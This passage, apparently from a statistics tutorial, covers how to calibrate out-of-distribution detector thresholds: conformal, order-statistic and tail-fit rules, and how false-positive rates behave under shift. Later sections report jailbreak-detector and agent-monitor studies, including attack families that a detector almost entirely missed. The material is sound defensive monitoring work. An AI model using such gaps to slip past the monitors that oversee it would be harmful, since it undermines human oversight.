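The midpoint does well on a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, where both errors count the same. Detector B's midpoint classifies 87.8% of inputs correctly, and no other threshold does better. Even for A and C, which have unequal spreads, the midpoint's accuracy is less than half a percentage point below the best possible.

The midpoint is also useful for a first look at a new score, when there may be only a few dozen examples. With 20 ID and 20 OOD examples, detector B's estimated midpoint would usually be within about 0.16 of the true one, which gives a false-positive rate between 9% and 16%. Twenty examples are too few to estimate where the top 1% of ID scores begins.

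When two populations lie very far apart, almost any threshold between them works. *Resistor Hopping KLJN Noise Communication Using Small Bias Voltages* (2025), on a scheme for sending messages through electrical noise, therefore uses midpoints between mean signal levels, but only when each mean is far more than three standard deviations from the gap between the levels. Where the levels overlap, it uses a threshold that accounts for the spreads and base rates. Three standard deviations would not be enough for a detector that processes many inputs. If the midpoint is exactly that far above the ID mean and the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate is 0.13%, or about 1,350 false alarms per million ID inputs.

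Some developers may use a midpoint without realising it. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, outputs a probability, and software usually sets the threshold at 0.5. Zhang explains that this threshold falls at the midpoint when both classes are normal with equal spreads and are equally common. A probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers and left at this default therefore has a threshold suited to data in which half the answers are deceptive.

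### Setting the threshold from ID scores alone

With the ID quantile rule, the operator scores a held-out set of ID inputs and picks the lowest threshold that at most a fraction α of the scores exceed. With 2,000 scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 21st-highest score. How much the realized FPR may differ from 1% depends mainly on the number of ID scores.

This is the best single cut-off within the budget, because any higher threshold catches no more OOD inputs and any lower one exceeds the budget on the held-out set. Neyman and Pearson proved the stronger result that if a rule flags exactly the inputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds some value *k*, no other rule with the same or a lower false-positive rate detects more.

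The proof compares this rule with any competing rule, which must drop some of the flagged inputs and may add others. The dropped inputs have more than *k* units of OOD probability for each unit of ID probability, and the added inputs have at most *k*. The competing rule can't add more ID probability than it drops without exceeding the budget, so it can't gain OOD probability overall.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the likelihood ratio is the optimal score for OOD detection whether the operator limits one error rate or weighs the two errors by cost. The two rules differ only in where they place the threshold, so an operator can switch between them without changing a well-designed detector. Real scores only approximate the likelihood ratio, and some, like detector A's, are far from it.

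The rule uses only ID scores, so it cannot show how many OOD inputs the detector will catch. At a 1% false-positive rate, detectors A, B and C all get the same threshold because their ID scores have the same distribution, yet A catches 16.5% of OOD inputs and C catches 75%. The operator still needs OOD examples to estimate the detection rate, but unrepresentative examples would only make that estimate wrong and would not change the number of false alarms.

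A common shortcut replaces the quantile with a formula:

*t* = ID mean + λ · ID standard deviation.

*Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026) sets the threshold λ standard deviations above the mean score, with λ = 1, to tell authentic printed security patterns from counterfeits. If the scores are normal, λ = 1 gives a false-positive rate of 16%, while a rate of 1% requires λ = 2.33 and a rate of 0.02% requires λ = 3.54. If the scores are exponential, those last two values of λ would give rates of 3.6% and 1.1%. The error grows as the target rate falls, and at the strictest setting there would be more than 50 times as many false alarms as planned. Choosing the threshold by counting how many in-distribution scores exceed it avoids assuming a distribution, provided there are enough scores.

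A single quantile can also spread false alarms unevenly across classes. If 5% of the animal app's ordinary photographs show sheep, a threshold could have a 1% false-positive rate by flagging one sheep photograph in five and no other ordinary photographs. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes this problem in tissue images from drug safety tests. A threshold that accepted 99% of all ID scores flagged almost no healthy tissue, but it flagged a significant fraction of the known abnormalities, which also counted as ID. The remedy was to set a separate quantile for each class and use the one for the class the model predicts.

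*Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) reports similar unevenness with ordinary photographs. Its detector models each class's scores with a normal distribution and, without using any OOD examples, sets each class's threshold to flag the same share of that class's ID images. Separate thresholds need enough ID data for each class, and a class with widely spread scores gets a loose threshold that lets more OOD inputs through. Separate thresholds make most sense where false alarms on one group would be unfair or especially harmful.

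An operator who knows both the budget and the approximate costs can calculate a threshold from each and use the higher one, provided the likelihood ratio rises with the score, as it does for detector B. In the service with 100 OOD inputs among a million, the two reviewers' budget of 0.02% puts B's threshold at 3.54. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule gives 4.13, and the team should review about 18 false alarms a day and spend its remaining time on other work. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the cost rule gives 2.15, which would produce nearly 16,000 false alarms a day. The threshold then has to stay at 3.54, and the difference is a good reason to hire more reviewers or add an automatic second check.

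## Calibrating the threshold on in-distribution data

The ID quantile rule keeps the false-positive rate within the budget on the calibration set, but the rate on new ID inputs will be somewhat different. The operator can calculate the likely difference before deploying the detector, because it depends only on the size of the calibration set and the threshold's rank among the calibration scores.

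The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the detector, including the model, the layer it reads, any preprocessing and the formula for the score.
2. Set aside *n* ID inputs that played no part in step 1. If the alarm unit is a whole task, these are *n* whole tasks.
3. Score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Choose a rank *r* from *n* and the budget α, and put the threshold at the *r*-th highest score.
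5. Raise an alarm only when a new input scores strictly higher than the threshold.

### Fresh data and tied scores

The calibration inputs must be new to the detector. Inputs it has already seen can score lower than new ones, as in Khosla and Gangadharaiah's chatbot test, which makes the threshold too low. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that calibration works only if one fixed scoring rule, fitted on other data, scores both the calibration inputs and the new ones. This also rules out inputs that were used to choose a layer or tune a setting.

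Some detectors have an easily overlooked part that must be fitted before the threshold is set. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use a generative model to turn an image into something that should look like random noise if the image is ID. They measure in two ways how far the result departs from noise, convert each measurement into the share of ID images with a lower value, and take the larger share as the OOD score. If the two measurements are independent, about 2% of ID images (1 − 0.99²) score above 0.99, rather than 1%, because each image has two chances to exceed it. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use half of their calibration images to convert the measurements and the other half to set the threshold.

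Some detectors give many inputs the same score. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs share the top score of 1.00, perhaps because of rounding. Setting the threshold at any of the top 30 scores then puts it at 1.00. Flagging scores of 1.00 or more would flag about 3% of ID inputs, while flagging only higher scores would flag almost none. With the strict rule, which flags only scores above the threshold, ties can't push the false-positive rate over the budget, but they can leave most of the budget unused. Storing scores at full precision removes most ties. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, break the remaining ties at random, which uses the full budget but leaves it to chance whether some inputs raise an alarm.

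### The distribution of the false-positive rate

Assume that the scores have no ties and that the calibration inputs are independent draws from the ID population. For each calibration score, let *U* be the false-positive rate of a threshold placed there, which is the chance that a new ID input scores higher. *U* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as the discussion of ROC-AUC showed. Higher scores have smaller values of *U*, so the true false-positive rate of a threshold at the *r*-th highest of the *n* calibration scores is the *r*-th smallest of *n* independent draws from that uniform distribution.

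For that number to lie close to *u*, *r* − 1 of the others must fall below *u* and *n* − *r* above it. Its density is thus proportional to

*u*^(*r*−1) · (1 − *u*)^(*n*−*r*),

which is the Beta(*r*, *n* − *r* + 1) distribution. Its mean is *r*/(*n* + 1), and for small *r* its standard deviation is roughly √*r*/*n*. Neither the detector nor the shape of its scores appears in the formula, so the same calculation serves a softmax score, a distance and a probe.

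### A guarantee on average

The conformal rule keeps the mean of this distribution at or below α by setting the threshold at the *r*th highest calibration score, where *r* is the largest integer for which *r*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target false-positive rate of 1%, α(*n* + 1) is 10.01, so the threshold is the 10th highest score. The plain quantile allows ten of the 1,000 scores to exceed the threshold, so it uses the 11th highest score. This gives an average false-positive rate of 1.1%.

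Papers often state the conformal rule as a p-value. For a new input with score *s*,

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm if *p* ≤ α. This happens exactly when *s* is above the *r*-th highest calibration score, so the two versions give the same alarms. The added 1 counts the new input itself. A new ID input is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking, and it lands in the top *r* with probability *r*/(*n* + 1).

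The guarantee covers an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With the 10th highest of 1,000 scores as the threshold, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of calibrations, and it is above 1% in 46% of them. For the service with a million inputs a day, that range is about 4,800 to 17,000 false alarms a day. The error would not average out over time, because the same threshold applies every day. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* about a company with one expensive calibration set. They note that a large fraction of users may hold an "unlucky" set whose p-values are systematically wrong.

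### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, choose the rank so that the true rate stays within the budget with confidence 1 − δ. The rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than *r* of the *n* random numbers fall at or below α. Each does so with probability α, so

P(FPR > α) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · α^*j* · (1 − α)^(*n*−*j*), summed over *j* from 0 to *r* − 1,

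where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The order-statistic rule takes the largest *r* for which this sum is at most δ. Any statistics package or spreadsheet can calculate it as a cumulative binomial probability.

For 1,000 inputs, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the sum is 2.9% at *r* = 5 and 6.6% at *r* = 6, so the threshold is the 5th highest score. The table compares this rule with the other two. The last column gives detector B's detection rate at the average false-positive rate.

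| Rule | Threshold | Average FPR | Range in 95% of calibrations | Chance that FPR exceeds 1% | Detection by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 11th highest | 1.1% | 0.55% to 1.83% | 58% | 52% |
| Conformal | 10th highest | 1.0% | 0.48% to 1.70% | 46% | 50% |
| Order statistic | 5th highest | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.02% | 3% | 40% |

The confidence costs detector B about a fifth of its detections. Detector A would lose more than half, falling from 16.5% to 7%.

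Tong and colleagues tested their order-statistic rule on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 inputs from the class to protect and a 5% limit on the false-positive rate. The plain quantile kept the actual rate within the limit in only about half of the datasets, and averaging the error over five folds, as in cross-validation, did no better. The order-statistic rule did so in at least 95%, as designed.

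An operator who recalibrates every week, or runs dozens of detectors with one review team, can reasonably use the conformal rule, because thresholds that give too many false positives are offset by others that give too few. The order-statistic rule suits an operator who calibrates once and has promised to keep the false-positive rate below a limit.

The guarantee applies to a single false-positive budget fixed in advance. An operator who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results needs a bound that holds for all thresholds simultaneously, and Bates and colleagues provide several. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 95% confidence, a threshold at the highest calibration score has a false-positive rate of at most 0.30% if the operator chose it in advance, or at most 0.60% under one of the simultaneous bounds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*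 (2024) applies corrections of this kind to benchmark results, replacing each measured false-positive rate with a deliberately conservative estimate.

### How many calibration inputs a budget requires

The strictest threshold a calibration set can offer is its highest score. The true rate there exceeds α only if none of the *n* random numbers falls at or below α, which has probability (1 − α)^*n*. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

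*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The conformal rule only needs 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. The table gives both minimums, with δ = 5%.

| Budget α | Conformal rule | Order-statistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 4,999 | 14,978 |

The 59 in the first row is the minimum that Gao's browser setting failed to reach. These are the smallest sizes at which a threshold exists, and more data gives a better one. With 299 inputs and a 1% limit on the false-positive rate, the order-statistic rule sets the threshold at the highest score. The false-positive rate then averages 0.33%, a third of the limit, and detector B catches about 35% of OOD inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the rule sets the threshold at the 84th highest score, the average rate is 0.84%, and B catches about 48%, close to the 50% it would catch at a false-positive rate of exactly 1%.

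The conformal rule is also unreliable near its minimum sample size. With 4,999 inputs and a budget of 0.02%, the true rate exceeds the budget in 37% of calibrations. It can reach 0.06%, which would give the two reviewers 600 false alarms a day instead of 200.

A sample of 100,000 would work much better, and live traffic is the only practical source of that many inputs. At 100 OOD inputs per million, the sample would contain about ten. A perfect detector would rank all ten at the top, so the 20th highest score, which the conformal rule selects, would be the 10th highest ID score, and the false-positive rate would be half of what was planned. This contamination makes the detector miss more OOD inputs but doesn't add false alarms, and a reviewer can remove most of it by checking the few dozen highest-scoring inputs.

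A large calibration set can contain little information if its inputs are correlated, as when a thousand frames come from ten videos. If one odd video supplies all the high scores, the Beta formula, which assumes independent inputs, will make the threshold look far more certain than it is. Taking one frame from each of many videos avoids the problem. All of these guarantees also assume that live ID inputs come from the same population as the calibration set.

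### A calibrated gate for language-model services

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied conformal calibration to a gate that rejects requests outside a language model's intended service. For a shop's chatbot, for example, the gate should let through requests about orders and returns but reject a request for medical advice before the model answers. The gate's score comes from a linear probe on one layer's activations. They used both ID and OOD requests to fit the probe and choose the layer, but set the threshold using only separate ID requests, with a false-positive limit of 5%. They compared this threshold with one tuned on a ROC curve, which requires OOD examples.

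| ID texts | Conformal: FPR, detection | ROC-tuned: FPR, detection |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 4.5%, 100% | 0%, 93.4% |
| Film-review sentences | 4.0%, 100% | 0%, 95.4% |
| Banking requests | 8.6%, 100% | 0%, 94.3% |
| Travel requests | 1.1%, 100% | 0%, 94.1% |
| Half of a bank's 77 request types | 1.4%, 94.5% | 1.4%, 94.9% |

The conformal rates range from 1.1% to 8.6%. Li and colleagues describe them as close to the target, which is generous, but the rates are consistent with a guarantee that holds on average. The calibration sets contained only a tenth of each dataset's ID texts, so some were probably small. With 100 calibration inputs and a 5% budget, the true rate lies between 1.6% and 9.9% in 95% of calibrations, and a small test set makes the measured rate vary even more.

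The ROC-tuned thresholds stayed within the false-positive budget in all five tests. In four of them, they were stricter than necessary and missed about 5% to 7% of the OOD requests, all of which the conformal threshold caught. The gate separates most of these datasets almost perfectly, so many thresholds would have done well and the comparison is not demanding. A better argument for the conformal threshold is that an operator knows what false-positive rate to expect before running any test, whereas ROC tuning does not fix that rate at 5%.

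In another experiment, a more direct test of the calibration, Li and colleagues ran the gate with five different scores on new film-review sentences from the same collection as the calibration set. Averaged over five random splits of the data, the gate flagged 5% or 6% of the sentences with each score.

### Estimating the tail when data are short

If the budget is below 1/(*n* + 1), no threshold taken from the ranks can meet it, even on average. The operator can then fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests which curve to use. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level *u* approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If *K* of the *n* calibration scores exceed *u*, then

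FPR(*t*) ≈ (*K*/*n*) · (1 + ξ(*t* − *u*)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a heavier one. Setting the right side equal to α gives the threshold:

*t* = *u* + (β/ξ) · ((*K*/(*n*α))^ξ − 1).

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that researchers recognised quite early that anomaly detection is a problem of this kind. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) fits the curve to scores that measure how improbable an input is under a model, and argues that the tail can be estimated well even if the model is poor. It expects accurate results in large samples if β and ξ are estimated well.

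That proviso is the main difficulty. Suppose the operator has 1,000 normally distributed ID scores, fits the curve to the highest 50 and wants a rate of 0.02%. If the fitted curve had exactly the right mean and variance above *u*, ξ would be about −0.13 and the true rate would be 0.023%, close to the target. But 50 scores are too few to estimate ξ precisely. With the same mean, an estimate 0.2 too low gives a true rate of 0.11%, and one 0.2 too high gives 0.001%. The million-input service would raise 1,100 false alarms a day in the first case and ten in the second.

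Assuming ξ = 0 avoids having to estimate it, but makes the result depend on the scale used for the score. On normal scores, an exponential tail fitted above the same level gives a threshold with a true false-positive rate of 0.004%. If the detector reported e^*s* instead of *s*, the ranking of inputs would not change, but the same method would give a rate of 0.076%. A threshold based on ranks flags the same inputs in both cases.

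Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, prove that a fitted threshold can hold an error rate well below 1/*n*. They study missed detections, but the mathematics is the same with the classes swapped. The proof excludes heavy tails and requires the scores to approach the Pareto shape quickly. Log-normal scores, such as e^*s* here, do not approach it quickly enough. Gruffaz and colleagues call their analysis an optimistic scenario and warn that estimates of ξ can be unstable in small samples.

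*Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) makes a stronger assumption, that both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, which lets it set a threshold from very few examples. Its motivating case is a set of lung cancer patients of whom only 31 have the rarer type, while a rank-based threshold would need 59 held back for calibration alone. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe another way to make more use of a small dataset. They train the detector several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data and scoring that part. Every input then contributes a calibration score, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

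The position paper *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls a threshold from a fitted tail "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". It recommends checking the false-positive rate on held-out data, but confirming a rate of 0.02% takes as many ID inputs as calibrating the threshold directly to that rate. Tail fitting therefore seems best as a stopgap while the operator collects more data.

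### Controlling the share of false alarms in a batch

An operator who tests many inputs together can limit the share of alarms that are false instead of the false-positive rate. This share is one minus the precision, and its expected value is the false discovery rate. The share is counted as zero when there are no alarms.

The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For a batch of *m* inputs and a target *q*, it sorts the p-values in increasing order, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *qk*/*m*, and flags the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values. A p-value cut-off of *qk*/*m* flags at most about *qk* ID inputs out of *m*, which is a share *q* of the *k* alarms. The threshold is therefore looser when many inputs in the batch look unusual.

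Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because an unrepresentative set distorts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below *q*, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents this as a standard result. The dependence does invalidate some other methods, such as Fisher's, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues showed that, with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs and a nominal error rate of 5%, Fisher's method raises a false alarm on about 20% of batches that contain no OOD inputs.

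The procedure may miss most anomalies when a batch contains only a few. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so flagging *k* inputs requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *qk*/*m*. In an example from Hennhöfer and Preisach, *n* and *m* are both 1,000 and *q* is 10%, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten. A perfect detector finds all the anomalies if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five, because the procedure then flags nothing unless enough ordinary inputs also happen to score very high.

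With enough calibration data, the ROC curve at low false-positive rates limits how many anomalies the procedure can find. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two detectors, each with a ROC-AUC of 0.9, on batches in which 5% of inputs were anomalies. One found 49.5% of the anomalies and the other found 0.02%. They also tested three detectors on each of eight real datasets, with 2,000 calibration inputs and five anomalies in each batch of 100. In 17 of the 24 combinations, the procedure found fewer than 15% of the anomalies. Across the combinations, its success correlated more strongly with the detection rate at a 0.5% false-positive rate (rank correlation 0.92) than with ROC-AUC (0.43).

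Whether an input raises an alarm also depends on what else is in the batch. With one anomaly among ten inputs, the typical chance of finding it was between 22% and 33%, depending on the detector. When Hennhöfer and Preisach added 90 ordinary inputs, that chance fell to between 4% and 9%, although the anomaly's p-value had not changed.

Like the conformal threshold, this guarantee holds only on average. Across the real datasets, a median of 37% of calibration sets gave a false discovery rate above the 10% target. A stricter version from Bates and colleagues cut this to 5% or less, but it also reduced the median share of anomalies found from 10.3% to 0.7%. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, add that the share of false alarms in a single batch can be far above the average. They also show that raising *q* after seeing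 too few alarms breaks the guarantee. They provide an upper limit on the share of false alarms that holds at all thresholds simultaneously, so the operator can choose a threshold after looking at the data. They obtain this limit by simulating how the p-values of ordinary inputs vary together, a pattern that doesn't depend on the detector or the data.

This approach is of little use for the service with 100 OOD inputs in a million. To flag a single input in a day's batch with *q* at 50%, the operator would need almost two million calibration inputs, and detector B would still catch as few OOD inputs as it did with a 50% precision target. Controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense for batches in which at least a few percent of inputs are OOD and the detector gives many of them extreme scores.

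If a whole stream of requests may be OOD, a detector can combine weak evidence from each request. SCOPE keeps a running product that starts at 1, multiplies it by about 6 for every rejected request and by about 0.74 for every accepted one, and declares the stream OOD if the product reaches 100. If the gate's true false-positive rate is at most 5%, a stream of ID requests has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Because this guarantee depends on the true rate, the order-statistic rule would be a safer way to set the gate's threshold than the conformal rule Li and colleagues used. On closely related banking requests, one score caught only 18% of individual OOD requests, but the running product identified 76% of the OOD streams.

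### No promise about the detection rate

Like the plain ID quantile, these methods leave the detection rate unknown. A detector that gives every input a random score can still be calibrated to a 1% false-positive rate, but it then catches only 1% of OOD inputs. Bomatter and colleagues prove that their detector's false-positive rate approaches the target as the calibration set grows, but they state that they can't control its miss rate without assumptions about the OOD population. They derive a formula for the miss rate only after assuming that OOD inputs are either more likely or less likely than ID inputs to lie far from the centre of the data.

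In one of SCOPE's tests, the ID texts were newsgroup posts and the OOD texts came from a collection of sentence pairs. Three scores that measure how far a text's activations lie from those of ID texts had ROC-AUCs between 0.80 and 0.84. With thresholds calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate, all three caught 0% of the OOD texts, fewer than random flagging would have. A linear probe had a lower ROC-AUC, 0.75, but caught 40%.

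## Checking that the false-positive rate holds on live inputs

Every calibration rule described so far, including the conformal one, assumes that live ID inputs come from the same population as the calibration set. This assumption can fail when the mix of classes changes, as when users of the animal app start sending more photographs of sheep, or when new users or topics arrive. It can also fail because the developer calibrated on a curated collection that never resembled live inputs, or because someone updated the model that supplies the scores, so that the same inputs get different scores. Gao's agent monitors, which had a false-positive rate of nearly 19% on a 10% budget, are an example of a mismatch.

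### How far the rate can move

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives a general upper limit of α + ε on the false-positive rate when the live ID population differs from the calibration population by a total variation distance of ε. This distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any one set of inputs. The flagged inputs are one such set, so the probability of flagging an input can't differ by more than ε between the two populations.

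The limit offers little protection when the target false-positive rate is very low. Suppose 2% of live in-distribution inputs are of a kind missing from the calibration set, and all of them score above the threshold. A target rate of 1% then becomes an actual rate of about 3%, while a target of 0.02% becomes about 2%, a hundred times the target.

Smaller changes that affect all inputs matter too. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and they all rise by 0.5 after calibration.

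| Intended FPR | Threshold | FPR after the rise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.5% | 5 times |
| 0.02% | 3.54 | 0.12% | 6 times |

The relative increase is larger at stricter thresholds because the bell curve falls more steeply further out. The service with two reviewers would get about 1,200 false alarms a day instead of 200.

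A wider spread of scores can also raise the false-positive rate. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a detector of watermarks, which are statistical marks that a model leaves in its text. It looks for one specified kind of input, so it is not strictly an OOD detector. With its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on one model's unmarked text, it flagged 0.9% of that model's unmarked text but 4.7% of human text. Scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the model's own unmarked text and 1.0 to 1.3 on other unmarked text. If the scores were normal with equal means, that difference alone would raise a 1% rate to between 1.8% and 5.4%. Calibrating on all four sources of unmarked text kept the rate near 1% on each but modestly reduced detection.

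Some detectors are less sensitive to a change of source. Bista and colleagues tested three classifiers for one named kind of input, unwanted email, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on one collection of ordinary mail. On a different collection, one classifier had a false-positive rate of 2.1%. With the collections swapped, another had a rate of 1.7%. The third stayed below 1% in both tests.

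The largest increase in false-positive rate came from a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026). For each of two models, its threshold flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies used for calibration. With new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies (8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from the other. No flags in 192 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so chance can't explain either increase.

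### Thresholds set on curated prompts

The most detailed evidence on curated calibration data comes from *Beyond AUROC* by Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026). They tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. These detectors look for a specific kind of input, so they are not strictly OOD detectors.

Tehabsim and colleagues ran five detectors on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Four of the detectors use signals inside the model. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of benign and malicious reference prompts, layer by layer. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect uses hidden states, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth, included for comparison, measures only how improbable the prompt's wording is.

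They first set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's false-positive rate on Llama 2 stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. They next applied the same thresholds to 500 ordinary prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, and then recalibrated the thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The table shows MTK's results, with detection averaged over twelve families of attack.

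| Model | FPR on real prompts, curated threshold | FPR after recalibration | Detection after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

The other detectors had the same problem. With thresholds set on Dolly, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had a false-positive rate above 5% on ToxicChat, and 19 did on WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts.

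The false-positive rates exceeded the target because Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the probe, one likely reason is that the benign reference data included other Dolly prompts, which made the calibration prompts look unusually familiar. The small calibration sample does not explain the high rates. With 200 prompts, chance would rarely push the true rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave lower rates than calibrating on Dolly.

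Thresholds transferred between ToxicChat and WildChat more reliably than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. An operator without live data should therefore calibrate on real traffic from another service rather than on a clean set of instructions, then recalibrate once live inputs are available.

MTK's detection rate had depended partly on a loose threshold. After recalibration, its average fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3.

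### Families of attack that the new threshold missed

Detection rates differ widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. On Llama 3, the recalibrated MTK caught at least 40% of the attacks in each of eleven families but only 0.2% in the twelfth, SAA, although its ROC-AUC for SAA was 0.918. A detector with equal spreads, like detector B, would catch about 55% at the same ROC-AUC and false-positive rate. The SAA prompts score higher than most ordinary prompts but just below the threshold, like many of detector A's OOD inputs.

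On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms among the 500 ordinary prompts, so only 11 ordinary prompts scored between the two thresholds. An operator who set the threshold using 200 calibration prompts could get either result by chance.

The gaps also varied between models. On Mistral, MTK detected every SAA prompt but only 10.8% and 12.4% of the prompts in two other families, although its ROC-AUC was above 0.92 for both.

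At a 1% false-positive budget, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average detection rate of any internal detector, 41.6%. MTK had the highest average ROC-AUC in the study on that model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. The simple wording check caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at this budget, but its average over all families never exceeded 17.1%. Running it alongside an internal detector could therefore help, but the two would have to share the false-positive budget.

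Changing MTK's reference data can improve detection of one attack family and worsen detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, and then recalibrated. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, that average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who edits the reference data therefore needs to set a new threshold and retest the detector on every known family.

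The study used public attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. All four models are also small and old.

### A changed mix of classes

The overall false-positive rate is an average of the rates for each class, weighted by how common the class is:

FPR = *w*₁ · FPR₁ + *w*₂ · FPR₂ + …,

where *w*ⱼ is the share of ID inputs in class *j*. In the earlier example, a threshold with a 1% rate flagged one sheep photograph in five and nothing else. If sheep go from 5% to 30% of the animal app's ordinary photographs, the rate rises to 6%, even though each sheep photograph is as likely to raise an alarm as before.

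Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how unequal these rates are in image classifiers. They compared a single threshold, set for a 5% false-positive rate, with a separate 5% threshold for each class that the classifier might predict. These are the results for a score based on the classifier's largest output, converted to OOD as the positive class:

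| Number of classes | Range of class FPRs, single threshold | Highest class FPR, separate thresholds | Detection: single, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 5.1% | 61%, 58% |
| 100 | 0% to 16.2% | 6.1% | 27%, 29% |
| 1,000 | 0% to 27.1% | 10.0% | 43%, 35% |

Setting a separate threshold for each class made the false-positive rates much more even across classes, and usually changed the detection rate by only a few percentage points. But the evenness is probably exaggerated. In the ten-class test, the false-positive rates had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points across classes. With about 1,000 test images per class, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the thresholds were presumably set on the same images used to measure the rates.

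With separate thresholds, the order-statistic rule's minimum of 299 ID inputs for a 1% budget applies to each class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 299,000. A precise threshold takes far more. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for estimating a false-positive rate *p* to within a relative error *r*:

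*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*² · *p*).

Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 ID inputs per class, or 64,000 for ten classes. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes are the hardest. If one input in 1,000 belongs to a class, finding 299 examples means sorting through about 300,000 inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points to earlier work that groups related classes when each has few examples. For example, the animal app could use one threshold for both sheep and goats.

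If the operator knows the new mix, reweighting the existing calibration set takes less work than collecting a new one. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends this for hospitals that can estimate the mix from past patient records. The operator weights each calibration score by its class's new share divided by its old share. For the app, each sheep score gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each score from any other animal gets 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. The operator then sets the threshold so that 1% of the total weight lies above it.

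Reweighting assumes that the inputs within each class have not changed. Separate thresholds depend on the predicted class, so they also require the classifier's mistakes to stay much the same. Neither method helps if the sheep photographs start to look different because users have bought new phones.

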